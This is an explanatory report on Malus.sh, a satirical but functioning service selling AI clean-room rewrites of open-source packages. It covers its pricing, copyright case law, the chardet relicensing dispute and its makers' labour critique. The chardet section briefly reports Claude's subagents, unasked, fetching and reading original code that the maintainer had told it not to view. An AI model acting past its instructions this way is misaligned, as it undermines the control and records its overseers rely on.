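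Some forum users described the site as both a joke and real. In *Malus.sh*, a post on a Polish electronics forum, p.kaczmarek2 called it exaggerated satire but noted that it could still rewrite a module. On Lemmy, artifex posted the 404 Media story with "satire" in quotation marks. Another user there compared the site to a boss who says you're fired, laughs and tells you it's a joke, but has really fired you.

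The least hesitant verdict is the AI-generated entry in the OECD register, which classes Malus as an incident, meaning that harm has already happened, rather than a hazard, which might cause harm later. The entry does not mention satire. Its reasoning is that the tool works, so the violation of intellectual property is "realized and ongoing". The tool does work, which Techstrong's writer had missed, but it doesn't follow that it violates intellectual property. A working tool infringes copyright only if its output does, and whether it does is the legal question Malus was built to raise. The register carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views, so the entry is weak evidence of what anyone there thinks.

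### Why the mistake was easy

Several Hacker News users mentioned Poe's law, an internet adage that readers cannot reliably tell a parody of an extreme view from the real thing unless the author signals that it is a parody. Malus had plenty of signals, but they worked badly, partly because real companies had already used most of them in earnest. When Besse shared the site on Lemmy in *Clean Room as a Service*, the one visible reply was from a user who couldn't tell whether it was satire "because every real AI Bro startup reads like satire".

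The offer was also plausible. Companies dislike attribution and the AGPL, clean-room rewriting has a long legal history, and Hacker News readers knew that AI could write code. One user there had described almost the same two-model scheme as a theory 16 days earlier, and was alarmed to find it for sale.

The quarrel over chardet was only days old when the site reached Hacker News, and some users assumed it was a response, although Ayrey and Nolan had presented Malus in January. Readers who had just watched a respected programmer use Claude to relicense a library had good reason to think that somebody might sell the same service to companies. Malus's proposal could also be carried out, whereas most satire of this kind proposes something too monstrous for anyone to attempt. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), for example, recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food.

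One Hacker News user posted the same correction at least five times, saying the site was not satire because you could pay through Stripe and it would create code for you. Others kept answering that it was obviously satire, because of Chad Stockholder. They were arguing about different things. "Satire" describes the tone and purpose of MalusCorp's writing, and a satirical site can still have a working checkout. On another forum, a reader who had looked up the two men behind Malus complained that people saw only two options, a light-hearted joke or an earnest business. This reader guessed that the pair took the threat seriously enough to risk a lawsuit and force the issue into court.

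One Hacker News user tested the site by paying 51 cents for a rewrite of a small package called "copyleft". The user received what looked like new code with full documentation, decided to delete it, and then asked whether it was still satire if the people behind the site "actually provide the literal service they're satirizing".

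## How an order works and what the company earns

An order at Malus starts with package.json, the manifest that lists the packages a JavaScript program uses and the versions it accepts. Because the manifest doesn't contain the packages' code, the site looks up each package's unpacked size in npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The unpacked size is the total size of a package's files after decompression. The site calculates a price from these sizes and sends the customer to Stripe to pay by card.

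After the customer pays, the two AI agents write the specifications and the new code. Malus tests the code, scans it for security flaws and delivers it under the MalusCorp-0 License, together with ten specification documents.

### What customers can order

The site accepts packages of up to 10 MB and orders of up to 50 packages. Most JavaScript packages are far smaller than 10 MB, but some important ones are not. Version 5 of TypeScript, Microsoft's widely used extension of JavaScript, unpacks to more than 20 MB.

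The limit of 50 packages matters because a manifest lists only the packages that a program uses directly. A program with 30 entries in its package.json may download several hundred packages. If Malus rewrites only those 30, the new versions must either reproduce what the packages underneath them do or keep using the originals, which would leave a company with an AGPL package four levels down still subject to that licence. 404 Media reported that the charge covers data "across the project's various dependencies", which could mean only the listed packages or every package the program downloads.

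Nolan made a larger claim at FOSDEM, where he said he had automated the rewriting of entire SBOMs. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists every component in a program, including the indirect ones. For many commercial programs, the SBOM would be too long for one order.

Malus also can't rewrite TruffleHog, the program that inspired it. Ayrey's company writes TruffleHog in Go, a language the site doesn't even claim to support. Nor does the site claim to support Java, the language of Log4j, a library that Nolan said on stage he had already replaced. Customers could in principle order the other packages he named there (colors.js, faker.js and node-ipc), since all three are JavaScript.

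### What an order costs

At a cent per kilobyte, a 1 MB package costs about $10. A package at the size limit costs about $100, and the largest order the site allows costs about $5,000.

Malus.sh probably charges the rate it advertises and counts a kilobyte as 1,024 bytes, as programmers often do. Techstrong gives a price of $13.78 for Lodash, and npm lists version 4.17.21 at about 1.41 MB unpacked. At the advertised rate, a package of that size would cost about $13.77 if a kilobyte is 1,024 bytes, or $14.10 if it is 1,000.

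On 12 March 2026, the Hacker News user who had tried to upload chardet got a quote for a JavaScript manifest instead, and thought the price looked like a fixed rate of $1 per megabyte. That is a tenth of the price that 404 Media reported in April.

| Order | At $0.01 per KB | At $1 per MB |
|---|---|---|
| Lodash (1.41 MB) | About $14 | About $1.40 |
| One package of 10 MB | About $100 | $10 |
| 50 packages of 10 MB | About $5,000 | $500 |

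Malus may have raised its price tenfold between those dates, or the user may have misplaced a decimal point. The user gave neither the quote nor the sizes of the packages, so nobody can check the arithmetic, and Malus does not seem to have announced a price rise. A misplaced decimal point is probably the simpler explanation, but that is a guess.

Another user paid 51 cents for a small package, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the price may reflect Stripe's minimum more than the size of the package. Stripe won't process a card payment in US dollars below 50 cents. A tiny package like left-pad would cost only a few cents at the advertised rate, and Malus couldn't charge that little for an order containing nothing else.

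Unpacked size is easy to charge for because npm publishes it, but it is a poor measure of the work. Lodash's download contains the whole library in one file, a compressed copy of that file, and hundreds of small files that provide the same functions one at a time. A customer pays for all of them, although an agent needs to understand each function only once. Many packages also include long documentation. But a short piece of code that handles dates or encryption can be very hard to rewrite correctly, and Malus would charge very little for it.

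### Whether the first agent reads the source code

According to the website, the agents work only from public documentation, the instructions that a package's authors publish for users. In other accounts, the first agent reads the package's source code. The difference affects how easily the package's authors could argue that Malus copied their work.

At FOSDEM, Ayrey and Nolan described a first robot that reviews the code itself. At Phoenix, Dave likewise studied IBM's BIOS before he wrote his specification.

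Later descriptions mostly agree with the talk. 404 Media wrote that the service uses AI to "ingest" the customer's chosen software and that its makers modelled it on the copying of IBM's BIOS. In *Can AI legally clone open source?*, an article about the project, the law firm Marks & Clerk says the first agent is pointed at "the content" of an open-source project. *This company killed open source*, a video interview with Nolan, is the clearest. Its presenter explains that the first agent uses the original code to write the specification.

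The presenter said that sentence, not Nolan. Nolan had just described how Phoenix's first engineer could look at IBM's source code, and the presenter applied the description to Malus. Nolan was also in character for the interview, introducing himself as chief executive of the Malice Corporation (the transcript's spelling). He may well have explained the system off camera, but the video doesn't show it.

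Little besides the website supports the other side. p.kaczmarek2 repeats the site's claim on the Polish forum and adds that the first team in a clean-room project works without access to the source code. Some projects work that way, but Phoenix, the example Nolan keeps using, did not.

The account in which the agent reads the code is better supported, because it matches the only demonstration the makers have given and makes more sense as engineering. The documentation for a small package may be a single page with a few examples that show how to call the functions but not how they handle unusual input. An agent working from that page would have to guess the rest or rely on what it had learned about the package in training.

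None of this proves how the paid service works. The accounts all depend partly on what Nolan and Ayrey have said or shown, and Nolan could have made the service stricter than the demonstration. But MalusCorp's promise about documentation is part of the same sales copy as the offshore subsidiary, so it deserves less weight than an ordinary company's description of its product.

A customer could check the website's account against the ten specification documents. If they describe things that appear only in the source, such as the steps of an internal calculation or the names of private functions, the first agent almost certainly read the source or remembered it. The account becomes more believable if the documents contain nothing beyond the published documentation. Nobody seems to have published a set of these documents.

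### Testing and delivery

404 Media reported that Malus does performance testing and scans for common vulnerabilities "to make sure the output is functional". These checks are useful, but they can't establish that a replacement does the same thing as the original. A performance test mainly measures how fast the code runs. A security scan can catch familiar mistakes, such as running untrusted input as a command, but a package can pass and still give wrong answers.

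Left-pad shows how this could happen. If a program calls it to pad the number 17 to five characters with zeros, it should return 00017. JavaScript often treats the number zero as false, so a careless version of left-pad would act as if no padding character had been given and use spaces. The original has a few extra characters of code to prevent this. If the first agent left that detail out of the specification, the second agent could easily make the mistake. Tests written from the same specification wouldn't catch it, because they wouldn't check padding with zeros.

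A better check would run the original package's own tests on the replacement. Many open-source projects publish large test suites that cover bugs users have found over the years. But the tests are also copyrighted code, and the second agent isn't supposed to see any of the original code. Malus would have to run the tests separately and report failures to the agent without showing it the tests. Neither 404 Media nor the video says whether Malus does this.

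The customer gets a copy of the package's functions as they stood on one day, with no promise of later repairs. A programmer still has to swap it in for the original and check that the rest of the program works. Lodash could need a lot of checking, because a large program may call its functions in thousands of places.

### Evidence that the output works

404 Media reported that the service does what it advertises, and Nolan told the publication "It works", but the article does not describe its reporter placing an order. p.kaczmarek2 also writes that Malus.sh can rewrite a module, without describing an attempt. The best public evidence from a customer is still the Hacker News post about the 51-cent package, whose buyer decided to delete the code.

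Together these accounts make it very likely that Malus delivers something to people who pay. They don't establish whether the replacements work in real programs, or how much the new code resembles the old. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either.

For about $14, a programmer could do such a test by ordering a new Lodash, running the original's public tests on it, and searching the two versions for matching passages. Lodash would be an easy case, though, because it probably appears many times in the training data of any language model trained on public code. An obscure package would be a harder test of the specification, because the second agent would have memorized little or nothing of the original, and it would probably cost less too.

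With so few tests, it is also hard to compare Malus with what a programmer could do alone. Anyone with a subscription to an AI coding tool can repeat the left-pad demonstration on something larger. Malus saves the customer that effort and may keep the two agents apart more reliably. A company that wanted to rely on the separation in court would need evidence of it, and might well prefer to run the agents itself and keep its own records.

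### The company and its income

Speaking as himself, Nolan told 404 Media that Malus is a real, profitable limited liability company with a bank account, and that it had "probably hundreds" of dollars by the time of the April report. That sum is too small to be much of a boast. 404 Media did not report seeing the company's accounts or specify whether the money was sales, profit or the bank balance.

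If they were sales, they covered little code. At a cent per kilobyte, $100 buys 10 MB and $1,000 buys 100 MB, the equivalent of about 7 to 73 packages the size of Lodash. If every customer spent 51 cents, there were roughly 200 to 2,000 orders. If Malus really charged only $1 per megabyte in March, the amount of code would be up to ten times larger.

A single order of the maximum size would have brought in at least five times as much as all the company's actual orders together. MalusCorp's fictional client Patricia Bottomline paid $50,000, which is 50 to 500 times the real company's total revenue. At the real price, that would buy about 5 GB of rewritten code, spread over ten orders of the maximum size. Marcus Wellington III, who needed to replace 847 packages before selling his company, would have to place 17 orders even if all his packages were small.

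Malus plausibly makes a profit on a typical order, though perhaps not much. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages perhaps three or four characters in code, so Lodash is about 400,000 tokens. In early 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens that its Opus model read and $25 per million that it wrote. At those rates, reading all of Lodash once and writing the same amount of new code would have cost about $12. Stripe's standard American fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents would take another 70 cents, leaving about a dollar of the $13.78.

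This calculation is rough because Nolan has not said which model the service uses. A cheaper model would leave the company far more money, and a sensible agent would not write out Lodash's duplicate files. But agents also use more tokens to reread and correct their work. At $1 per megabyte, the same order would lose money with an expensive model. If the price was ever that low, this would have been a good reason to raise it.

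Very small orders are worse for the company. Stripe's fee on a payment of 51 cents is about 31 cents, so Malus keeps 20 cents to cover the AI and the website. Keeping a company registered also costs money. Delaware, a popular state for registering American businesses, charges each limited liability company $300 a year, which could be most of what Malus had earned. Nolan's "profitable" probably means customers paid more than the AI cost, not counting the hours he and Ayrey spent on the project.

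Neither 404 Media nor the video gives the real company's registered name or says where it was formed. Some American states do not publish the names of a company's owners, so searching a state register for Ayrey or Nolan might find nothing. There also seem to be no serious terms of service, only comic fine print. A customer whose order went wrong would therefore have trouble telling which promises were part of the contract or whom to sue.

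In *This company killed open source*, the presenter calls Malus a real company with real paying clients but doesn't name any. No business seems to have said publicly that it uses code from Malus. When asked about legal threats, Nolan said he had received no cease-and-desist letters, only "love letters" from fans. He said some fans loved the joke and others asked where he and his colleagues lived so they could visit in the night. He was in character, so his answer is weak evidence. It could still be true, because Malus has made so few sales that an original author might not have noticed anything to complain about.

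The video probably dates from late spring 2026, when the presenter was still sending viewers to the website. There seems to be no later public account of a completed order, a new price or a closure, so it is unclear whether Malus was still taking payments at the end of the year.

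## Whether the legal claim behind the joke holds

MalusCorp promises "legally distinct code with corporate-friendly licensing". That means the new code doesn't infringe the copyright in the old code, and the buyer can license it like any other company property. Under American law, a careful rewrite probably doesn't infringe, but no court has yet decided a case in which an AI did the rewriting, and no original author seems to have sued over a Malus rewrite. The buyer probably gets no copyright in what the AI wrote, but many buyers could manage without one.

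### Ideas and expression

The argument for Malus starts with *Baker v. Selden*, the bookkeeping case that Ayrey retold at FOSDEM. The Supreme Court left Selden's system free to use because somebody who wants to own a method has to apply for a patent, and an examiner then checks that the method is new. If copyright in a book also covered the method it described, the author would get a monopoly without that check. The Court also let Baker use ruled columns and headings much like Selden's, because nobody could use the system without similar ones.

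The Copyright Act of 1976 excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. Left-pad's idea is to add characters until a text is long enough, and there are only a few sensible ways to write that. Courts give little or no protection to code that is largely dictated by its idea. Lodash's developers, by contrast, made thousands of choices about how to divide up the work, and a court may protect some of those choices as well as the lines of code. Someone who changes every line can therefore still infringe, just as a translator can infringe the copyright in a novel without keeping any of its words.

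This makes the specification the weak point of a clean room. A specification that describes only what a package does gives the second agent nothing protected to copy, but one that goes through the original's internal functions one by one could let the agent reproduce the protected structure without seeing the code. The long specification that Ayrey and Nolan got for left-pad hardly matters because the program is so simple, but an equally detailed one for Lodash could be a problem.

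A replacement also has to keep the names of the functions that other programs call, or those programs will stop working. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of such names and definitions from Java for its Android phones was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The Court did not decide whether copyright covered the lines at all. Malus would probably benefit from that ruling, but fair use depends on the facts. Google used the lines to build a new platform, while Malus sells a substitute for the original.

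### What courts have said about clean rooms

Case law has validated the clean-room method, as 404 Media wrote, but no court seems to have ruled on the famous copies of IBM's BIOS by Columbia Data Products and Phoenix. Doctorow writes in Pluralistic that IBM sued Columbia in 1982 and lost, but the usual histories don't mention such a case. IBM did sue two other makers of compatible computers, Corona and Eagle, over their BIOS code in 1984, and both settled.

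The clean-room method got its first important support in *NEC v. Intel* (1989). Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had already written its product, but to produce evidence for the trial, it hired an outside engineer to write new microcode from a specification. His version resembled Intel's in many of the same places as NEC's product did, which the judge took as strong evidence that the chip's design had caused the similarities.

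*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) is closer to what Malus sells. Claude Arney, a programmer, had taken code from his former employer, Computer Associates, to Altai and used it for about 30 percent of a new program. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked away Arney's copy and kept him off the rewrite. It gave eight other programmers a description of what the code had to do, and they rewrote it in about six months. Altai paid $364,444 in damages for the copied version, but the courts found that the rewritten version did not infringe.

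The appeals court in that case also set out a test that American judges still use for software. The judge first breaks the original program down into levels, from its general purpose to its individual lines. The judge then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything required for efficiency or compatibility, and compares what is left with the new program.

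A developer can also win without a clean room. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS while learning how to imitate it. An appeals court ruled that this was fair use, and Connectix's final product contained none of Sony's code. A clean room is mainly a way to prove independent work. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, calls it "just an optimization in case of litigation", in a line Blanchard quotes in *chardet rewrite controversy*. Copying code to study it is less of a legal problem for Malus than it was for Connectix, because open-source licences let anyone copy and read the code.

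European law makes a similar distinction. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that copyright in a program does not cover what the program does. The case concerned World Programming, which had imitated the statistics software SAS without seeing its source code.

### When the clean team has already seen the code

A traditional clean room works as evidence because the second team can swear that it never saw the original. That proof isn't available for a language model trained on public code, and such models sometimes reproduce code from their training data. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), programmers gave examples of the AI tool Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code.

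Telling the second agent not to copy would not be a defence either, because people can infringe without meaning to. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord".

But Harrison lost because the two songs were nearly the same. To win a case like this in the United States, a copyright owner generally has to show that the other side had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to protected parts of it. Training on the original code makes access much easier to show, which deprives Malus of its best evidence, but it doesn't establish similarity. A court would still have to compare the two programs.

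### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is the best-documented case so far. The library guesses which encoding a piece of text uses, meaning which numbers stand for which letters. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's detector into Python, and it inherited the LGPL. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. It has more than 130 million downloads a month.

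Blanchard wanted chardet to become part of Python's standard library, which comes with the language. Chardet's licence, the LGPL, had blocked that in 2015. The old design was also slow, so in February 2026 he had Claude write a new one, which took five days. He released it on 2 March as version 7.0.0, under the MIT licence and the old name.

According to Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, Pilgrim reappeared two days later and argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. He said that calling it a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard agreed that he had not used a real clean room, but said that a clean room was only a way to ensure that the new code was independent, which he could show by measurement.

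Blanchard published the transcripts of the rewrite, which are more revealing than anything available about Malus. He wrote the specifications, although he had known the old code for more than a decade, and Claude wrote the new code. When Blanchard asked, Claude could also describe the design of the old chardet in detail from memory, but it left out several components and invented names for things that have none in the source.

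Blanchard had told Claude not to look at the old code, and on the first day he blocked its attempts to open his copy. Later he deliberately showed it some old files of data and tools that were almost entirely his own work. Claude's largest exposure to the old code came two days after it had finished the detection engine, when some of its subagents, helpers it starts for smaller tasks, fetched a 567-line file from the previous version and read all of it. Blanchard had not asked for this. In the project's history, 510 of the file's lines are credited to him and 32 to Pilgrim, but he admits that it contained design patterns from Mozilla's original.

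### How similar the code is

Blanchard then ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, on successive versions of chardet.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The averages are misleading, as the second row shows. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code and was still under the LGPL, but Blanchard had added so much other material that the average fell sharply. JPlag's maximum is the better figure here because it measures the overlap against the smaller of the two programs. For version 7.0.0 the maximum is 1.30 percent, which comes from three short passages: a list of imports, the set-up for a command-line tool, and a row of language codes that JPlag matched with something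 unrelated.

A second detector, Copydetect, found more overlap, reporting a 10 percent match between the file that Claude's subagents had read and the file that replaced it. Blanchard concedes that two of the overlaps are substantive: a way of recognizing one kind of encoding by counting zero bytes, and a table of nearly equivalent encodings. He argues that any encoding detector would need these, so a court would filter them out. That is plausible, but he is defending his own work, and a court might want another expert's opinion.

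Low scores alone also can't settle the matter. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would score low, but most people would still say it derived from the original. Chardet itself began as a translation from another programming language.

The better evidence for Blanchard is that the design changed. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side, gave each a confidence score, and picked the one with the highest score. The new version passes the text through twelve steps in a fixed order, and each step either gives an answer or narrows the options. He also found the same basic techniques in detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM, which suggests these techniques are common solutions to the problem.

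Most of the specialists who commented sided with Blanchard. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026) in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material that survived in the rewrite. Meeker, a lawyer who specializes in open source, thinks Fontana is probably right. In *The Chardet Controversy*, she calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. The Build's *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* argues instead that Pilgrim is right and that nothing Blanchard did with Claude gave him the right to relicense.

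Pilgrim's argument is weaker than it sounds, because the LGPL's conditions apply only if the new version contains or derives from the old one. Exposure to the old code makes that more likely but doesn't prove it. His complaint would seem stronger if it were about the name. Corbet suggests that a new package called "detectchar" would have raised far fewer eyebrows. Blanchard kept the name so that users would get the faster version automatically. Meeker treats the name as a trademark question and thinks Blanchard may well control it after so many years of work.

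After the backlash, Blanchard changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD. He told 404 Media that this satisfied many people who doubted that anyone could hold a copyright in AI-written code. The chardet release notes now describe version 7.0.0 as "0BSD-licensed", although an earlier chardet page called it "MIT-licensed".

The dispute does not seem to have reached a court. chardet's *Changelog* lists version 7.6.0 in August 2026 and marks most of the recent changes as written "via Claude". According to the description of chardet 7.7.0, the releases since the rewrite do not derive from the original code. Blanchard still has other contributors, who have sent in fixes.

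Chardet shows that an AI can write a replacement with very little measurable overlap, even for a library it knows well. It is less clear that Malus's replacements overlap so little. Blanchard wanted a faster design and chose one himself, while a Malus customer wants software that behaves like the original. Malus's first agent also probably reads the source, although a different agent writes the replacement.

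### What judges decided in 2026

The most relevant ruling of the year is *Doe v. GitHub*, issued on 16 September by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Programmers who had published open-source code sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their work without credit. They relied on a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. The court rejected this claim, holding that the tools had created new works that never had such notices, rather than removing notices from existing copies.

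The ruling helps Malus because "No attribution" is the first thing MalusCorp promises, and an author can't win under that law just because similar code lacks a notice. But the court wasn't deciding whether the code infringed copyright, and the programmers still have two claims for breach of contract. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by a technology trade group that filed a brief on the winning side, adds that close similarity can still be evidence that somebody removed a notice from a copy. Malus could be more exposed to that argument than Copilot, because each rewrite starts from a package the customer named.

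American judges have also continued to require substantial similarity in lawsuits over AI output, according to the legal news service MLex. In one case, reported in Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, a freelance artist said that a publisher had used AI to imitate his pictures. A New York judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown enough similarity. The case is about art, so it is only weak evidence of how a judge would compare two programs.

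The first real test may come from a commercial company. Willison predicted in March that well-funded lawsuits would follow once companies saw their own closed products under threat. Adobe now faces that threat. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes how the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to make early replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. Walled Culture expects legal challenges but doesn't report any. Because Adobe keeps its source code secret, Thomas would have a stronger defense than Malus against a claim that his AI had seen the original code. He might have a weaker defense against a claim that he copied the look of the menus and screens.

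According to *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its Claude Code tool in March. The company reportedly sent takedown notices against direct copies but not against a partial rewrite that a developer had made with OpenAI's Codex. This is weak evidence about the law, because Anthropic might have had trouble arguing that AI rewrites infringe when its own customers make them with Claude.

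### The argument from cost

Meredith Rose, a copyright specialist at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thought the legal logic was technically correct as far as she could tell, but she was uneasy about it. She told 404 Media that doing clean-room work by pressing a button was "kind of wild", because "human scale inefficiencies" shaped much of the law and courts accepted clean rooms partly because they took a lot of labour.

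Rose may be right about what made judges comfortable, but labour was not part of the legal test in *Baker* or *Altai*. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn a copyright, so it would be odd to require a programmer to work hard to avoid infringing one.

Cost could still matter where a copier relies on fair use, because judges consider how much the copying harms the market for the original. A service that can replace thousands of packages in a day might do more harm than one company that spends months on a single BIOS. But a rewrite that copies nothing protected doesn't need fair use, so cost would mainly matter for the function names and any other parts Malus did copy.

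Rose's point is stronger as an argument about whether the law should stay as it is. One Hacker News user compared it to a speed limit. A limit that police enforce now and then is a very different policy from the same limit enforced by a machine to the exact mile per hour. Likewise, the rule that anyone may reimplement an idea was a different policy when few could afford to do it.

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, thinks copyleft depends heavily on that friction. He had already begun rewriting readline, a library for typing commands, because of its GPL licence. Meeker is less worried. In her post on Malus, *Is Copyleft Dead?*, she writes that clean rooms could always get around a copyright, and that software should have to prove its value without the threat of a lawsuit. Neither thinks the courts are likely to restore the friction by requiring a minimum amount of work.

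### Whether anyone owns the new code

Doctorow's objection in Pluralistic applies even if the rewrite is legal. American copyright protects only what humans create, so he argues that the code Malus delivers belongs to nobody. A company that built the code into a product could not stop a competitor from copying that code and selling it at a 99 percent discount.

The law mostly supports him. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* recounts that in 2018 the inventor Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture he said his AI had made without a human author, and the US Copyright Office refused. The courts upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, the day Blanchard released his rewrite. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* says the Supreme Court's decision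 "essentially applies this principle nationwide". That is a little strong, because the Supreme Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it.

Thaler's case was also unusually simple because he had named the machine as the author. Cases where a person directs the AI are harder. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. But people can own the parts they write themselves, as well as their creative changes to the output or creative arrangement of it.

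The artist Jason Allen is challenging that position over a prizewinning picture he made with the image generator Midjourney, using hundreds of prompts. The Office wants him to limit his claim to his own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The court had not ruled by July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case, and it seems not to have done so since.

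A Malus customer contributes only a list of packages and a card number, much less than Allen did, so Doctorow is very likely right about the code as Malus delivers it. This matters little for the MalusCorp-0 License, because it imposes no conditions that anyone would need to enforce.

However, he is too quick to call the code public domain. If it contains protected parts of the original, their authors still own them, whether or not anyone owns the AI's additions. Meeker calls chardet's move to 0BSD a red herring as an answer to Pilgrim because Blanchard could give up only his own rights in the new version.

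A company can also protect uncopyrightable code in several ways. Its programmers can edit the code and own their edits. A competitor could still copy the unedited parts, but would have to identify them first. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are already documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. Secrecy works less well for JavaScript that runs in a web browser, because every visitor downloads a copy.

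Contracts can also restrict what customers do with public-domain code, although Pluralistic says that no licence agreement or terms of service can. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the licence on a disc of telephone listings even though it assumed that copyright did not cover the listings. Other courts have been less willing to enforce such licences. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, so a stranger who found the code could still use it.

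Doctorow's objection is weakest against a company that keeps the code on its own servers, because competitors never receive the code and the company doesn't need a copyright to stop them from copying it. These companies also have the most to gain from replacing an AGPL package, since they no longer have to share their source if the rewrite contains nothing protected from the original. Doctorow warns that combining AI rewrites with cloud services could enclose shared software more effectively than companies do now.

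## What Ayrey and Nolan said they wanted

When Nolan speaks as himself, he talks more about labour than about copyright. He told 404 Media in April 2026 that he had made Malus to make open-source developers feel how exposed they were. He was referring to who profits from their work and who loses a job when a company changes its plans. Ayrey has said much less about his aims, and he may not share Nolan's views.

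### Why the checkout had to work

Nolan expected "just satire" to be dismissed, as he says open-source developers mostly dismissed his research. In his account, they felt "too special and too unique and too intelligent" to be laid off.

This assumes that developers ignored the research out of vanity. They may also have read it and disagreed, or never come across it. Few programmers read papers on the political economy of software, so the last explanation seems at least as likely as Nolan's. A stunt can make the research better known, but it is less clear that it can change the minds of vain developers, because someone who thinks no machine could replace his code won't be persuaded when Malus rewrites a package as simple as left-pad.

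*The Cruel Optimism of Tech Work*, a study of 29 people who lost their jobs in the tech layoffs of 2022 and 2023, gives Nolan some support. "Cruel optimism" is the critic Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that gets in the way of a person's well-being, and the study applies it to how tech workers feel about their industry. But the study also describes tech workers as increasingly disillusioned, which is not how Nolan describes his audience. Because it covers only people who were laid off, it can't show what developers who kept their jobs believe.

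Because the checkout works, developers can't dismiss the satire by saying that nobody could really build such a service. The checkout also makes the threat personal, since the maintainer of a small JavaScript package can look up the price of replacing her own work, which may be less than a dollar.

The working checkout doesn't show that companies want to buy. Malus's low earnings, only a few hundred dollars by April, are no reason for developers to feel reassured either, because a company with a serious licence problem would be unlikely to take it to a supplier whose fine print is a joke. The checkout could persuade only readers who realized that it worked.

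Nolan does not seem to have said how he would know that Malus had succeeded. Attention isn't enough, since a mere joke could have attracted it. A fair test of his reasoning would be whether readers who knew the service was real took the problem more seriously than readers who thought it was fake. It would be better evidence if developers said Malus was a reason they had changed something about their working lives, for example by joining a union or refusing unpaid requests from large companies.

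The reactions that are easy to find are mostly about code. On one forum, a reader asked whether projects should start withholding their tests and documentation. Another replied that there was no need, because companies would return to the originals once the rewritten code got them hacked. The first reader was alarmed and the second unconcerned, much as Nolan had predicted, but neither mentioned anybody's job. Asahi Linux's move to the GPL also wouldn't count as a success for Nolan, because the project responded to AI rewriting with a stricter licence, and he thinks developers already put too much faith in licences.

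### Being used and winning

Nolan, who has studied open-source communities for more than ten years, says he keeps hearing that open source has won because most software depends on it. He told 404 Media that companies depend on "the wholesale exploitation of massive communities of workers", who think they are winning because Google uses their code.

The first half of this is hard to dispute. The number of companies that use a package measures how useful it is to them, not whether its author has an income, any security, or a say in what happens next. "Exploitation" is harder to establish, because many people choose this work, enjoy it, or get a good job through it.

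Some independent evidence comes from *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, in which Meluso and Trujillo (2025) surveyed developers about how visible their work was and whether they got credit for it. They found that roughly half of open-source work is "invisible", meaning that others don't fully see it, that it isn't properly compensated, or both. Moderating a project's discussions is a typical example. The definition includes moderating done by a well-paid engineer whose boss never notices it, so the finding doesn't mean that half of open-source work is exploited. The figure also comes from developers' own assessments, so many of them apparently know that their work goes unrecognized. That doesn't fit well with Nolan's picture of people deceiving themselves.

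Nolan also charges that developers treat an open-source licence as proof that they are ethical, even if their code ends up "in the supply chain of weapons that are committing war crimes". An open-source licence can't prevent that, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out any licence that excludes a field of use, such as arms making. Many developers would defend the rule. If every author could choose who may use a package, nobody could safely build on hundreds of them, and giving everyone the same freedom is itself an ethical aim. That is a good defence, but Nolan's point still holds, because the licence is the same whether the code runs in a hospital or a missile.

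He also mentioned developers whose friends "get the rug pulled out from under them" when a chief technology officer stops supporting a library. The licence keeps the library available to everyone, but it doesn't pay the people who used to maintain it. Nolan said he hoped Malus would make people "think critically about their position", which in context seems to mean their position as workers.

### Nolan's research on labour

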